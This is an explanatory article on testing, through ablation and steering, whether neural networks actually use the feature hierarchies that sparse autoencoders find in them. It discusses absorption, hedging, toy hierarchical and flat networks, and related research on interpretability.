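# Testing by Intervention Whether Neural Networks Use the Feature Hierarchies Found in Them

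## What it means for a network to use a feature hierarchy

A feature hierarchy arranges the properties a neural network represents from general to specific, with "animal" above "dog" and "dog" above "corgi". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, have reported such hierarchies in language and image models. They mostly find these hierarchies with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break another network's internal state into a sum of parts.

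A network uses a feature hierarchy when its computation follows that hierarchy. For example, its later layers might respond to "animal" as such, and respond separately to whatever makes an animal a dog. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so a tool that tracks which properties occur together will tend to place "animal" above "dog", even if the network doesn't use that hierarchy. Testing whether it does requires changing the network's internal state and measuring what happens next.

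### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. What an early layer adds at the token "dog" therefore remains available to later layers unless a layer in between cancels it. The activation, written *x* below, is the value of a token's vector at a chosen layer. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, *x* has 768 entries.

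No single entry need stand for "dog". On the prevailing hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, and fit in more concepts than there are entries by letting the directions overlap a little. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a large store of activations to recover these directions. Its encoder turns *x* into a long list of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero; this list is the sparse code. Its decoder then rebuilds *x* from the code:

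$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here σ sets negative or small values to zero, the *b* terms are constant offsets, and each indexed *d* is a decoder direction, the vector that one entry of the code adds to the reconstruction when active. Training reduces the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction while keeping the number of active entries low. For *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 small. In the 1,536-entry dictionary, about 40 entries were active per token on average.

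Each entry, together with its encoder weights and decoder direction, is called a latent. Suppose one latent is active on text about animals and another on text about dogs. The sum for the token "dog" might then contain four units of the "animal" direction, three units of the "dog" direction, and a few dozen other terms. A person or language model assigns these labels after looking through the texts on which each latent is active.

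A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any tool has found it, whereas a latent belongs to the dictionary. The distinction matters because latents can change with the size of the dictionary even when the network stays the same. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain some latents with information the smaller ones had missed, and others that only represent in a different form what the smaller ones already had. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A large one may have nine, one for each combination, because a single "blue square" latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than "blue" and "square" together. A latent labelled "dog" is therefore a hypothesis about a feature, and a link from it up to an "animal" latent is a second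 hypothesis that depends on the first.

### Parents, children and activation coverage

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, define parent and child by implication: one feature is the child of another if the parent is active every time the child is. For the features "dog" and "animal" this follows from what the words mean. For latents somebody has to count. The usual measure is the share of the child's activations on which the parent is active too:

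$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\#\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}}$$

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "activation coverage" for the fraction of a child latent's active tokens on which the parent latent is also active. It reports that earlier work accepts a pair as parent and child when this fraction exceeds a chosen threshold. If the "dog" latent is active on 1,000 tokens and the "animal" latent is active on 940 of those, coverage is 0.94. Swapping the two gives a much lower number, since most text about animals is about animals other than dogs, and this asymmetry makes "animal" the parent.

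The ratio can mislead in both directions. Absorption can make it low for a true pair, since the parent latent stays inactive in some cases where a child latent's decoder direction already includes the parent's component. The ratio can also be high for an unrelated pair if the supposed parent is active on a large share of all text.

Coverage concerns only when latents are active. There is also a proposal about how their directions relate. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build on the idea that the vector for a specific concept is the vector for the general one plus a contextual part. "Dog" would be "animal" plus what makes an animal a dog. A rough version of that second part, which anyone can compute from a finished dictionary, is the child residual, the part of the child's direction that is orthogonal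 to the parent's:

$$r_c = d_c - \frac{d_c \cdot d_p}{\lVert d_p \rVert^2}\, d_p$$

### Imposed and post-hoc hierarchies

A feature hierarchy is imposed if the dictionary's architecture or training loss specifies its parent-child links. It is post-hoc if researchers infer those links afterwards from dictionaries trained without them.

There are two main ways to impose a feature hierarchy. Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, must reconstruct the activation from their first few latents alone, then from progressively longer initial stretches, which pushes general concepts towards the front. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used five such stretches, from 2,048 latents up to 65,536. Explicit trees assign child latents to particular parents, and the design of Cao and colleagues sets a child's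 activation to zero whenever its parent's is zero.

Researchers also make post-hoc links in two main ways. One is to train dictionaries of different sizes separately and match each latent in a larger dictionary to the most similar latent in a smaller one. The other is to train a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first, as Leask and colleagues did when they split an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

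How a tree was obtained affects what a good score shows. If a tree switches off every child whose parent is inactive, its coverage is 1 by construction, even if the hierarchy is meaningless. The shape of a post-hoc tree depends partly on the settings used to build it. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents above a similarity threshold of 0.6 in their tree diagrams, and when a latent had several eligible parents, they kept only the closest to make the diagram readable. They warn against taking these trees as a full picture of the model's structure.

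### Ablation and steering

Ablation and steering are the two basic interventions. Both edit the activation at one layer and then let the rest of the network run on the edited version.

Ablating a latent removes its contribution, which changes *x* to *x* − *f*(*x*)*d*. Chanin and colleagues set the latent's activation to zero and measure the change in some downstream quantity, such as the gap between the network's score for the right next token and its average score for the wrong ones. They also add back the reconstruction error, the part of *x* that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Without this step, the measured change would include the effect of the dictionary's imperfect reconstruction as well as the effect of the latent.

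If removing the "dog" latent's contribution lowers the score of "tail" on prompts such as "The dog wagged its", that contribution was necessary for the network's usual answer on those prompts. This may not hold for other prompts. If the score doesn't change, the network could still be using information about dogs, since another latent may supply the same information.

Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to *x* at a chosen strength α, giving *x* + α*v*. The best-known example is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that Anthropic steered with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the running example, one could add the "dog" direction while the network processes a sentence about a pet whose species isn't stated. If "barked" becomes more likely, the direction is sufficient for that effect in that context and at that strength.

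Sufficiency of this sort is a fairly weak finding. A large α can push the activation to a value that no ordinary text would produce, and the later layers may respond in ways that play no part in their normal computation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar worry about dictionaries trained to reproduce the network's output. Such a dictionary could rely on a transformation in a later layer that the network normally leaves unused or uses for something else.

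### Summary, control and reading

At least three different claims go under the heading of a network "having" a feature hierarchy.

The summary claim is that the hierarchy describes the activations well. Latents are active together in the pattern that the tree predicts, and the dictionary rebuilds *x* with little error. The control claim is that removing or adding latents in the hierarchy changes the output in a way that fits their labels. The reading claim is that later layers read the parent separately from what distinguishes its children. "Reading" a direction in the activation means only that what the layers compute depends on it. For example, one part of the computation would depend on "animal", whichever animal it is, and another would depend on what sets dogs apart from cats.

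Evidence for the summary claim can be mistaken for evidence for the reading claim. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains several dictionaries together with links between them, and compares the result with links drawn afterwards between separately trained dictionaries. Parents and children are active together more often in the joint version, and the paper takes this as assurance that the links are "functionally grounded". But the training loss rewards a parent whose output equals the sum of its children's outputs, so one would expect better agreement from the loss alone, and the co-activation rates involve no later layer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a good hierarchy, including that a child be more specific than its parent and that siblings resemble each other.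 These requirements are sensible, but all seven can be checked from latent activations and embeddings of the inputs, without intervening on the network.

A made-up example shows why no test of that kind can establish the reading claim. Let *a*, *r* and *s* be perpendicular unit vectors, where *a* represents "animal", *r* represents what makes an animal a dog, and *s* represents what makes it a cat. Two networks have the activation *a* + *r* on dog text, *a* + *s* on cat text, and zero on anything else. They differ only in their later layers.

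The split network has one unit that measures the amount of *a* and raises the word "breathes", one that measures *r* and raises "barks", and one that measures *s* and raises "meows". The lookup network has a dog unit and a cat unit, but no unit for animals in general. The dog unit adds the amounts of *a* and *r*, subtracts 1.5, and doubles the result, or outputs zero if the result is negative. It raises both "breathes" and "barks" by its output. The cat unit does the same with *a* and *s*, for "breathes" and "meows".

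| Activation passed to the later layers | Split network: breathes, barks, meows | Lookup network: breathes, barks, meows |
|---|---|---|
| Dog text, *a* + *r* | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Cat text, *a* + *s* | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Dog text with *a* removed | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Other text with 2*a* added | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |

The two networks behave identically on ordinary text. Training a sparse autoencoder at this layer with the same random seed would also produce the same autoencoder for both, because the training data are the same. Every coverage ratio and tree would therefore match too. Yet the reading claim holds only for the split network, not the lookup network.

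The control claim does not distinguish the two networks either, at least if the experimenter measures only the output that matches the parent's label. Removing *a* eliminates "breathes" in both networks, and adding *a* produces it in both. The difference appears only in the children's outputs, "barks" and "meows".

There is evidence that the gap between describing activations and describing computation matters in real networks. Braun and colleagues point out that a standard sparse autoencoder may capture the structure of the dataset more than that of the network, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction of *x* whether or not later layers depend on what it reconstructs. They compared standard dictionaries on GPT-2 small with dictionaries trained to preserve the network's output. At about the same loss of performance, the standard dictionary needed 69 active latents per token, compared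 with 28 for the output-trained one. Much of what the standard dictionary's latents represented therefore made little difference to the network's predictions.

The same experiments also bear on sibling features. Latents in the standard dictionary were closer to their nearest neighbours than those in the dictionary trained on output alone, by 0.166 in cosine similarity. The researchers take this as a sign that more of the standard dictionary's latents were fine subdivisions of one category. Some of those subdivisions may matter for reconstruction but hardly at all for prediction. However, a third dictionary, trained to preserve the activations in later layers as well as the output, narrowed the gap to 0.04, so the later layers may well carry much of this fine structure forward. The dictionary trained on output alone also reproduced the later activations much worse than the standard one did.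 This suggests that its reconstructions led to similar predictions by a different path through the network, so a dictionary can preserve behaviour and still be a poor guide to how the network normally produces it.

The reading claim could also hold where the summary claim fails. A large dictionary can split "punctuation mark" into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. Bussmann and colleagues note that the general concept "might be functionally used by the LLM" even when it has no latent of its own and its direction survives only as a component shared by the specific latents. Similarly, a network could depend on "animal" at every later layer while the dictionary had latents for dogs, cats and horses but none for animals.

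## What ablation and steering should show if the hierarchy is used

The split network and the lookup network behave identically on ordinary text, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by editing the activation. Writing out both networks in full shows which edits do this, and how a dictionary that reconstructs the activation perfectly can still lead the experimenter to choose the wrong one.

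### Two networks with the same activations

Let *v* be the "animal" direction, and let *r*<sub>dog</sub> and *r*<sub>cat</sub> be the child residuals. As before, all three have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The activation *x* is *v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> on dog text, *v* + *r*<sub>cat</sub> on cat text, and zero on any other text.

Network H (for "hierarchical", the split network) reads each direction separately:

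$$\text{animal} = v \cdot x, \qquad \text{dog} = r_{dog} \cdot x, \qquad \text{cat} = r_{cat} \cdot x$$

Network F (for "flat", the lookup network) has one detector per child and obtains "animal" by summing the detectors:

$$g_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big((v + r_i) \cdot x - 1.5\big), \qquad \text{dog} = 2g_{dog}, \quad \text{cat} = 2g_{cat}, \quad \text{animal} = 2(g_{dog} + g_{cat})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On dog text, the dog detector's product is 2, which is above the threshold of 1.5, while the cat detector's is 1, so the cat detector stays off. Since *x* is the same in both networks on every text, every co-activation statistic is also the same.

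F computes an "animal" quantity, but only after its detectors have run. A dictionary trained on a later layer of F might find an "animal" latent that the layers after it use. Whether a network uses a hierarchy can therefore depend on which layer is tested.

### Removing and adding each direction

The table starts from dog text, except in the last row.

| Edit | Activation after the edit | H: animal, dog, cat | F: animal, dog, cat |
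|---|---|---|---|
| None | *v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Remove *v* | *r*<sub>dog</sub> | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Remove *r*<sub>dog</sub> | *v* | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Replace *r*<sub>dog</sub> with *r*<sub>cat</sub> | *v* + *r*<sub>cat</sub> | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Add *v* | 2*v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Add 2*r*<sub>dog</sub> to unrelated text | 2*r*<sub>dog</sub> | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

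In H, removing *v* eliminates the "animal" output and leaves the "dog" output unchanged. Removing *r*<sub>dog</sub> does the reverse. In F, either removal lowers the dog detector's product from 2 to 1, which switches the detector off and eliminates both outputs. A useful experiment therefore has to make both edits and measure both outputs after each. One steering experiment in the Pythia language models found that parent and child edits had equal effects on everything measured, which fits F better than H.

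Replacing "dog" with "cat", perhaps the most obvious experiment, cannot distinguish the two networks. It produces an activation that ordinary text about cats also produces, and both networks respond the same way to all such activations. Only an activation that ordinary text never produces can reveal the difference, so the worry about unnatural activations applies again.

Small edits ease the problem. If the experimenter keeps a fraction *t* of *v*, H gives *t* for "animal" and 1 for "dog", while F gives 2*t* − 1 for both, down to zero at *t* = 0.5. Removing a tenth of *v* barely moves the activation but is enough to distinguish H from F, because "dog" stays at 1 in H and drops to 0.8 in F.

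Real networks may well compute "animal" partly by reading *v* directly and partly from child detectors. If the direct reading supplies a share *w* of the output, removing *r*<sub>dog</sub> lowers "animal" from 1 to *w*. The share of the parent's output that remains after the child is removed therefore estimates how much of the parent's computation bypasses the children.

### How absorption makes H resemble F

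So far we have assumed that the experimenter knows *v* and *r*<sub>dog</sub>. In practice, the experimenter gets them from a dictionary and usually intervenes by setting one latent to zero. With an ideal dictionary, where the decoder directions of the "animal" and "dog" latents are *v* and *r*<sub>dog</sub> respectively, this gives the same results as the table.

Absorption changes them. Let δ be its strength, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and suppose that it affects dogs but not cats. The encoder and decoder directions are then:

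$$e_{animal} = v - \delta r_{dog}, \quad d_{animal} = v, \qquad e_{dog} = r_{dog}, \quad d_{dog} = r_{dog} + \delta v$$

On cat text the "animal" latent has activation 1, as it should. On dog text it has activation 1 − δ, and the "dog" latent has activation 1. Their sum is still exactly right:

$$(1 - \delta)\,v + (r_{dog} + \delta v) = v + r_{dog}$$

The reconstruction is perfect at every δ, so reconstruction error cannot be used to detect δ's value. But the ablation results depend heavily on δ. On dog text, zeroing the "animal" latent leaves δ*v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub>, and zeroing the "dog" latent leaves (1 − δ)*v*.

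| δ | Latent set to zero | Activation left | H: animal, dog | F: animal, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parent | *r*<sub>dog</sub> | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | Child | *v* | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | Parent | 0.5*v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | Child | 0.5*v* | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | Parent | *v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | Child | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At δ = 1 the two networks give the same results. Zeroing the parent latent does nothing, because it was already inactive, and zeroing the child latent removes both features. An experimenter who saw this in H would wrongly conclude that the network has a dog detector and does not use "animal" separately.

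Steering with the child's decoder direction fails in the same way, because at δ = 1 that direction is *r*<sub>dog</sub> + *v*, and adding it to unrelated text turns on both outputs in both networks. Steering with the parent's direction still works, since *d*<sub>animal</sub> is still *v*. The parent latent can therefore have no ablation effect on dog text and a strong steering effect elsewhere.

The experimenter can also avoid this problem by using the clean parent direction. To edit the parent, the experimenter removes everything in *x* that lies along *v*, whichever latent supplied it, instead of zeroing a latent. To edit the child, the experimenter uses the child residual of *r*<sub>dog</sub> + δ*v* with respect to *v*, which is *r*<sub>dog</sub> for any δ. These edits restore the difference between H and F.

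These tests require a parent latent. If the dictionary has absorbed "animal" into every child, the parent latent is never active and may never have learned *v*. The average of the decoder directions of *n* absorbed children can substitute for it. This average equals *v* plus a leftover of length 1/√*n*, so the substitute is rough for small families: its cosine similarity with *v* is about 0.82 with two children and 0.95 with ten.

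Training favours absorption because it makes the code sparser without worsening reconstruction. The two activations on dog text add up to 2 − δ, so a penalty on total activation falls steadily as δ grows. Many implementations keep decoder directions at length 1, which raises the child's activation to √(1 + δ²), but the total still falls, from 2 to about 1.41. In dictionaries that instead cap the number of active latents, complete absorption leaves room for one other latent on every dog text.

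Chanin and colleagues confirmed that training finds this solution. They built activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each, and trained a dictionary with four latents. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made a single change, so that one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one. The common feature's latent stopped responding whenever that rarer feature was present, and the decoder direction of the rarer feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct. The same group also found absorption in language models, where, for example, a latent for the word "short" also encoded that the word starts with S.

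### How hedging mixes the child into the parent

Absorption requires a latent for the child. A narrow dictionary may not have one, and it then distorts the parent latent in a different way. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the simplest case, a dictionary with a single latent and activations built from a parent and a child. In both its encoder and its decoder, the latent learned the parent plus a child component about a quarter as strong, rather than the parent alone.

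The cause is the reconstruction error. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with the child on 10 percent, which is one of the cases they analysed. A latent that points exactly at the parent misses the child entirely on that 10 percent, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent towards the child adds a small error on the 30 percent but reduces the error on the 10 percent. The best tilt is about 0.3 parts child to one part parent, which lowers the average error to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because the child never occurs without the parent, so tilting doesn't make the latent active more often.

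In H, zeroing the "animal" latent with a tilt of 0.3 subtracts about 1.19*v* + 0.36*r*<sub>dog</sub> on dog text. "Animal" falls from 1 to slightly below zero, as expected, but "dog" also falls, to 0.64. The experimenter would see that removing the parent damages the child and might take this as partial evidence for F, although H reads the two directions separately.

Hedging is harder to correct than absorption because it mixes some of the child's direction into the parent's decoder direction, which absorption leaves unchanged. This error carries over into the child residual. With a tilt of 0.3, a "dog" latent that points exactly along *r*<sub>dog</sub> has the child residual 0.92*r*<sub>dog</sub> − 0.28*v*. Adding this residual to an activation would strengthen "dog" and weaken "animal", and an experimenter could misread the weakening as competition between the two.

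To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained existing dictionaries further, with and without 64 new latents. If an old latent had represented part of a new latent's feature, its decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction once that latent exists. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Hedging was far greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every dictionary showed some. In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction was roughly its parent, since it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link style sheets and other files.

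These results matter for imposed hierarchies because the first stretch of a nested dictionary is in effect a narrow dictionary, and so prone to hedging. Nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. In the parent's encoder, absorption adds a negative amount of the child and hedging adds a positive amount, so the two can partly cancel. In an artificial case with one parent and three children, weighting the inner stretch's loss at 0.25 of the outer one's gave nearly exact latents. However, a single weight cannot always cancel both effects for every feature.

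Both distortions bias the experiment towards F, because absorption lets a child ablation remove the parent and hedging lets a parent ablation remove part of the child. Mistaking F for H is much harder. On dog text in F, "animal" and "dog" come from the same detector, so no edit can remove one without the other unless it adds enough of *r*<sub>cat</sub> to switch on the cat detector, which measuring "cat" would reveal. Cleanly separating parent and child is therefore fairly strong evidence for H, but failing to separate them is weak evidence for F until the experimenter has ruled out absorption and hedging.

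### An audit with known features

Researchers need an artificial network to measure exactly how often a latent with the right direction also has the right causal effect, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature was independently absent from 95 percent of inputs. The training loss weighted each feature less than the one before, and the network represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other ten.

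Bal then trained two dictionaries of 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations. One allowed four active latents per input and did well on the usual measure, which counts a feature as recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. The other allowed 13 and was deliberately poor.

For each of the 22 features, the audit took the latent with the closest decoder direction and intervened on it. The ablation test presented inputs containing only that feature, zeroed the latent, and ran the result through the network's real output stage. The score was

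$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{mean drop in the target feature's output}}{\text{mean absolute change in the other features' outputs}}$$

A score near 1 means the ablation affected the target no more than anything else. The steering test switched the latent on when the feature was absent and measured the rise.

The first version of the steering test always pushed the latent in the positive direction. This was an error because matching ignores sign, so a latent can match a feature while pointing in exactly the opposite direction. On a check model with such a latent, the push drove the target's output below zero, where the final ReLU clipped it, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Bal's software tests caught the mistake, and the corrected code requires the sign of the match as an input. In parent and child steering, an effect of exactly zero may also come from a push in the wrong direction,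 so it is weak evidence about the network until someone has checked the direction.

In the first full run, the good dictionary had a median ablation specificity of 168.8 and the poor one a median of zero. Bal repeated the audit with a fully deterministic version of the training code:

| Measure | Four active latents | Thirteen active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered (similarity of at least 0.90) | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
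| Recovered, but latent never active when the feature is present | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity (95% interval) | 133.8 (107.0 to 167.4) | 68.3 (22.0 to 105.9) |
| Median steering specificity (95% interval) | 37.7 (33.1 to 41.8) | 16.9 (14.2 to 21.3) |

The paper's abstract states that up to 77 percent of features passing the recovery bar were causally inert, meaning that the matched latent was never active when the feature was present. That figure comes from 17 of 22 matches in the first run of the poor dictionary. The paper reports that only one of those 17 had a similarity above 0.90, so nearly all of them would have failed the usual measure. The 2 of 22 and 3 of 18 in the repeat run are better estimates of how often a good match is misleading.

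The poor dictionary's recovery rate is also puzzling. It averaged 11 percent across three earlier seeds, with a standard deviation of 6 points, but was 82 percent in the repeat run. Bal attributes the changed counts to the deterministic code converging on different weights, which seems a weak explanation for so large a jump.

The two inert latents in the good dictionary are the most informative result, because their similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In each case the network had placed two features in opposite directions on one line, and the dictionary had learned one latent for the line. Latents cannot be negative, so the latent was active for one feature and inactive for the other. Ablating it had no effect on the second feature, but steering negatively along it raised that feature with a specificity of 310 in one pair and 203 in the other. Bal calls such a latent read-inert but not write-inert.

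A fully absorbed parent latent shows the same combination: ablating it has no effect on dog text, but steering with its direction works. Bal's features, however, were independent, so none was a parent or child of another. An inactive latent with an accurate direction is therefore not enough to diagnose absorption. An experimenter should also check whether a more specific latent is active in its place and carries the missing direction. Because the features were independent, the audit also doesn't test hierarchies. It could if the artificial network had parent and child features and an output stage like that of H or F, and the experimenter checked whether ablating latents revealed which output stage it had.

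Bal also tried the audit on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts defined by eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven latents was inert. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so the typical ablation affected its target concept hardly more than it affected other concepts. Seven cases at one layer are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the very high specificities in the artificial network are a poor guide to how specific parent and child ablations will be in a language model.

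### Whether lost parents return in larger dictionaries

If absorption hides the parent, a better dictionary might recover it. The absorption and hedging papers give reason to doubt that a larger dictionary would, since absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict that this trend eventually reverses and that sufficiently large dictionaries contain both parents and children.

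Their theory starts from the assumption that every representation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, with non-negative strengths:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i, \qquad \text{at most } K \text{ of the } z_i(x) \text{ non-zero}$$

They call the entries on the list atomic features. Their main result, the recovery principle, holds that a dictionary too small for the whole list still recovers the most common atomic features if it allows the right number of active latents. Enlarging the dictionary adds rarer features and keeps the common ones.

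For hierarchies, they consider families of one parent and two children in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of inputs on which family *i* is active, and let *T*(*n*) be the combined shares of all families outside the *n* most common. A dictionary with *m* latents recovers the activation patterns of all three members if

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$$

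where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. As *m* grows, the right-hand side shrinks and more families qualify.

One can make the argument informally by counting the latents available to one family. With one latent, the best choice is a blend of parent and children that is active for the whole family, much as in hedging. With two, it is *v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> and *v* + *r*<sub>cat</sub>, which is complete absorption with no parent latent left. With three, the parent can have its own latent again. A parent should therefore be present in small dictionaries, disappear in medium ones, and return in large ones. The researchers call this mesoscale feature splitting.

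This appears to contradict the algebra of absorption, in which a parent latent only adds to the loss on dog text, however large the dictionary, but the two make different assumptions about strengths. In H and F, "animal" and "dog" always have strength 1, so the single direction *v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> rebuilds every dog text perfectly. The theory assumes that strengths vary, with no fixed ratio between parent and child. If a text has "animal" at 0.9 and "dog" at 0.4, no multiple of *v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> rebuilds it exactly, and a separate parent latent reduces the error. Whether parent latents return depends on how independently parent and child strengths vary in real networks. For a feature like "starts with S", which a word either has or lacks, it isn't obvious that the strengths vary much.

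The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. For each model, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors. Around 70 percent of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, which goes against the view that latents simply fragment as dictionaries grow. The hierarchies they used were the first letters of words, cities within countries and continents, and the classification of species. At every level, the average accuracy of the best single latent peaked in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

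The clearest case of a returning parent is "starts with a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent was active in dictionaries for Gemini embeddings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle dictionary, Peng and colleagues wrote the decoder direction of the "ab" latent as 0.85 times the pure "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. This has the form *r*<sub>dog</sub> + δ*v*, with δ around 0.4. The "pure" directions are those of the largest dictionary, so the decomposition assumes that those directions are correct.

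The parent may have returned because of a looser limit on active latents rather than the dictionary's size. The researchers allowed 32 active latents per text in the four smallest dictionaries, 64 in the next three, and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit may be the main cause of splitting. If so, an experimenter who wants usable parent latents may have more success relaxing the limit than training a very large dictionary.

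The guarantee is also weak. In the version without hierarchies, if a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features covered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 latents, the guarantee covers a few hundred features, up to a constant factor, though simulations in the paper recovered many more.

The evidence concerns which latents are active and which directions recur, so it supports the summary claim. The vectors are the embedding models' final outputs, so no later layers process them. The researchers did no ablation or steering, and they name residual streams as a natural next step.

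Even in theory, a returned parent would have the right activations without necessarily having the right ablation effects. When a child never occurs without its parent, the same activation has many equally sparse decompositions. For any λ of zero or more,

$$v + r_{dog} = (1 + \lambda)\,v + (r_{dog} - \lambda v)$$

Both latents are active on exactly the right texts at every λ, which is why the theorem for hierarchies guarantees the recovery of activation patterns but not of directions. At λ = 0.4, zeroing the "dog" latent in H would raise the "animal" output from 1 to 1.4, and zeroing the "animal" latent would lower that output to −0.4. The experimenter could still tell H from F, because F loses both outputs in either case, but the sizes of the effects in H would partly reflect λ, which is a property of the dictionary.

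## The geometric argument that concept vectors act hierarchically

The example of networks H and F assumed that the "animal" direction is perpendicular to the direction that distinguishes dogs from other animals. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, gave a reason to expect this in language models. They required that adding a vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. They derived the right angle from this requirement, then looked for it in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, open models from Google and Meta.

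### Context vectors and output-word vectors

The argument concerns only the last step of a language model. By then the network has turned the text *x* into a single context vector λ(*x*), the final layer's output at the last token. Each token *y* in the vocabulary also has an output-word vector γ(*y*), which the model learned in training and which doesn't depend on the text. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

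$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y'))}$$

The odds between two words therefore depend only on the difference between their logits. If an edit to λ raises the logit of "dog" by 1 and does not change the logit of "table", the odds of "dog" against "table" are multiplied by *e*, about 2.7.

A model's behavior does not determine the angles between its output-word vectors. Multiplying every output-word vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every context vector by the inverse transpose of *A* would leave all the logits unchanged, but two output-word vectors that were perpendicular could end up 30 degrees apart. Whether the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to another vector therefore depends on the choice of *A*.

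Park and colleagues took their choice, the causal inner product, from an earlier paper by three of them. It relies on the idea of causally separable concepts, which are concepts that one can vary freely and independently. For example, one can change a word from male to female, or from English to French, in either order. The causal inner product is a choice of *A* that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. It also merges the two spaces, so that the direction that changes a concept when added to a context vector is the same as the direction that separates the concept's words, such as "king" from "queen". In practice they estimate it by whitening the output-word vectors:

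$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - E[\gamma])$$

This subtracts the vocabulary's average vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

### From the requirement to the right angle

In this account, "mammal" is below "animal" if every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list. A vector represents a concept if adding any positive amount of it, in any context, makes the concept more likely without changing concepts that are causally separable from it or below it. For example, adding the vector for "animal" must not change the probability of "mammal" relative to "bird".

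The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. "Dog" or "cat" is a choice below "animal", so adding the animal vector must not change the odds between these words. The animal vector must therefore have the same dot product with "dog" as with "cat", and with every other animal word.
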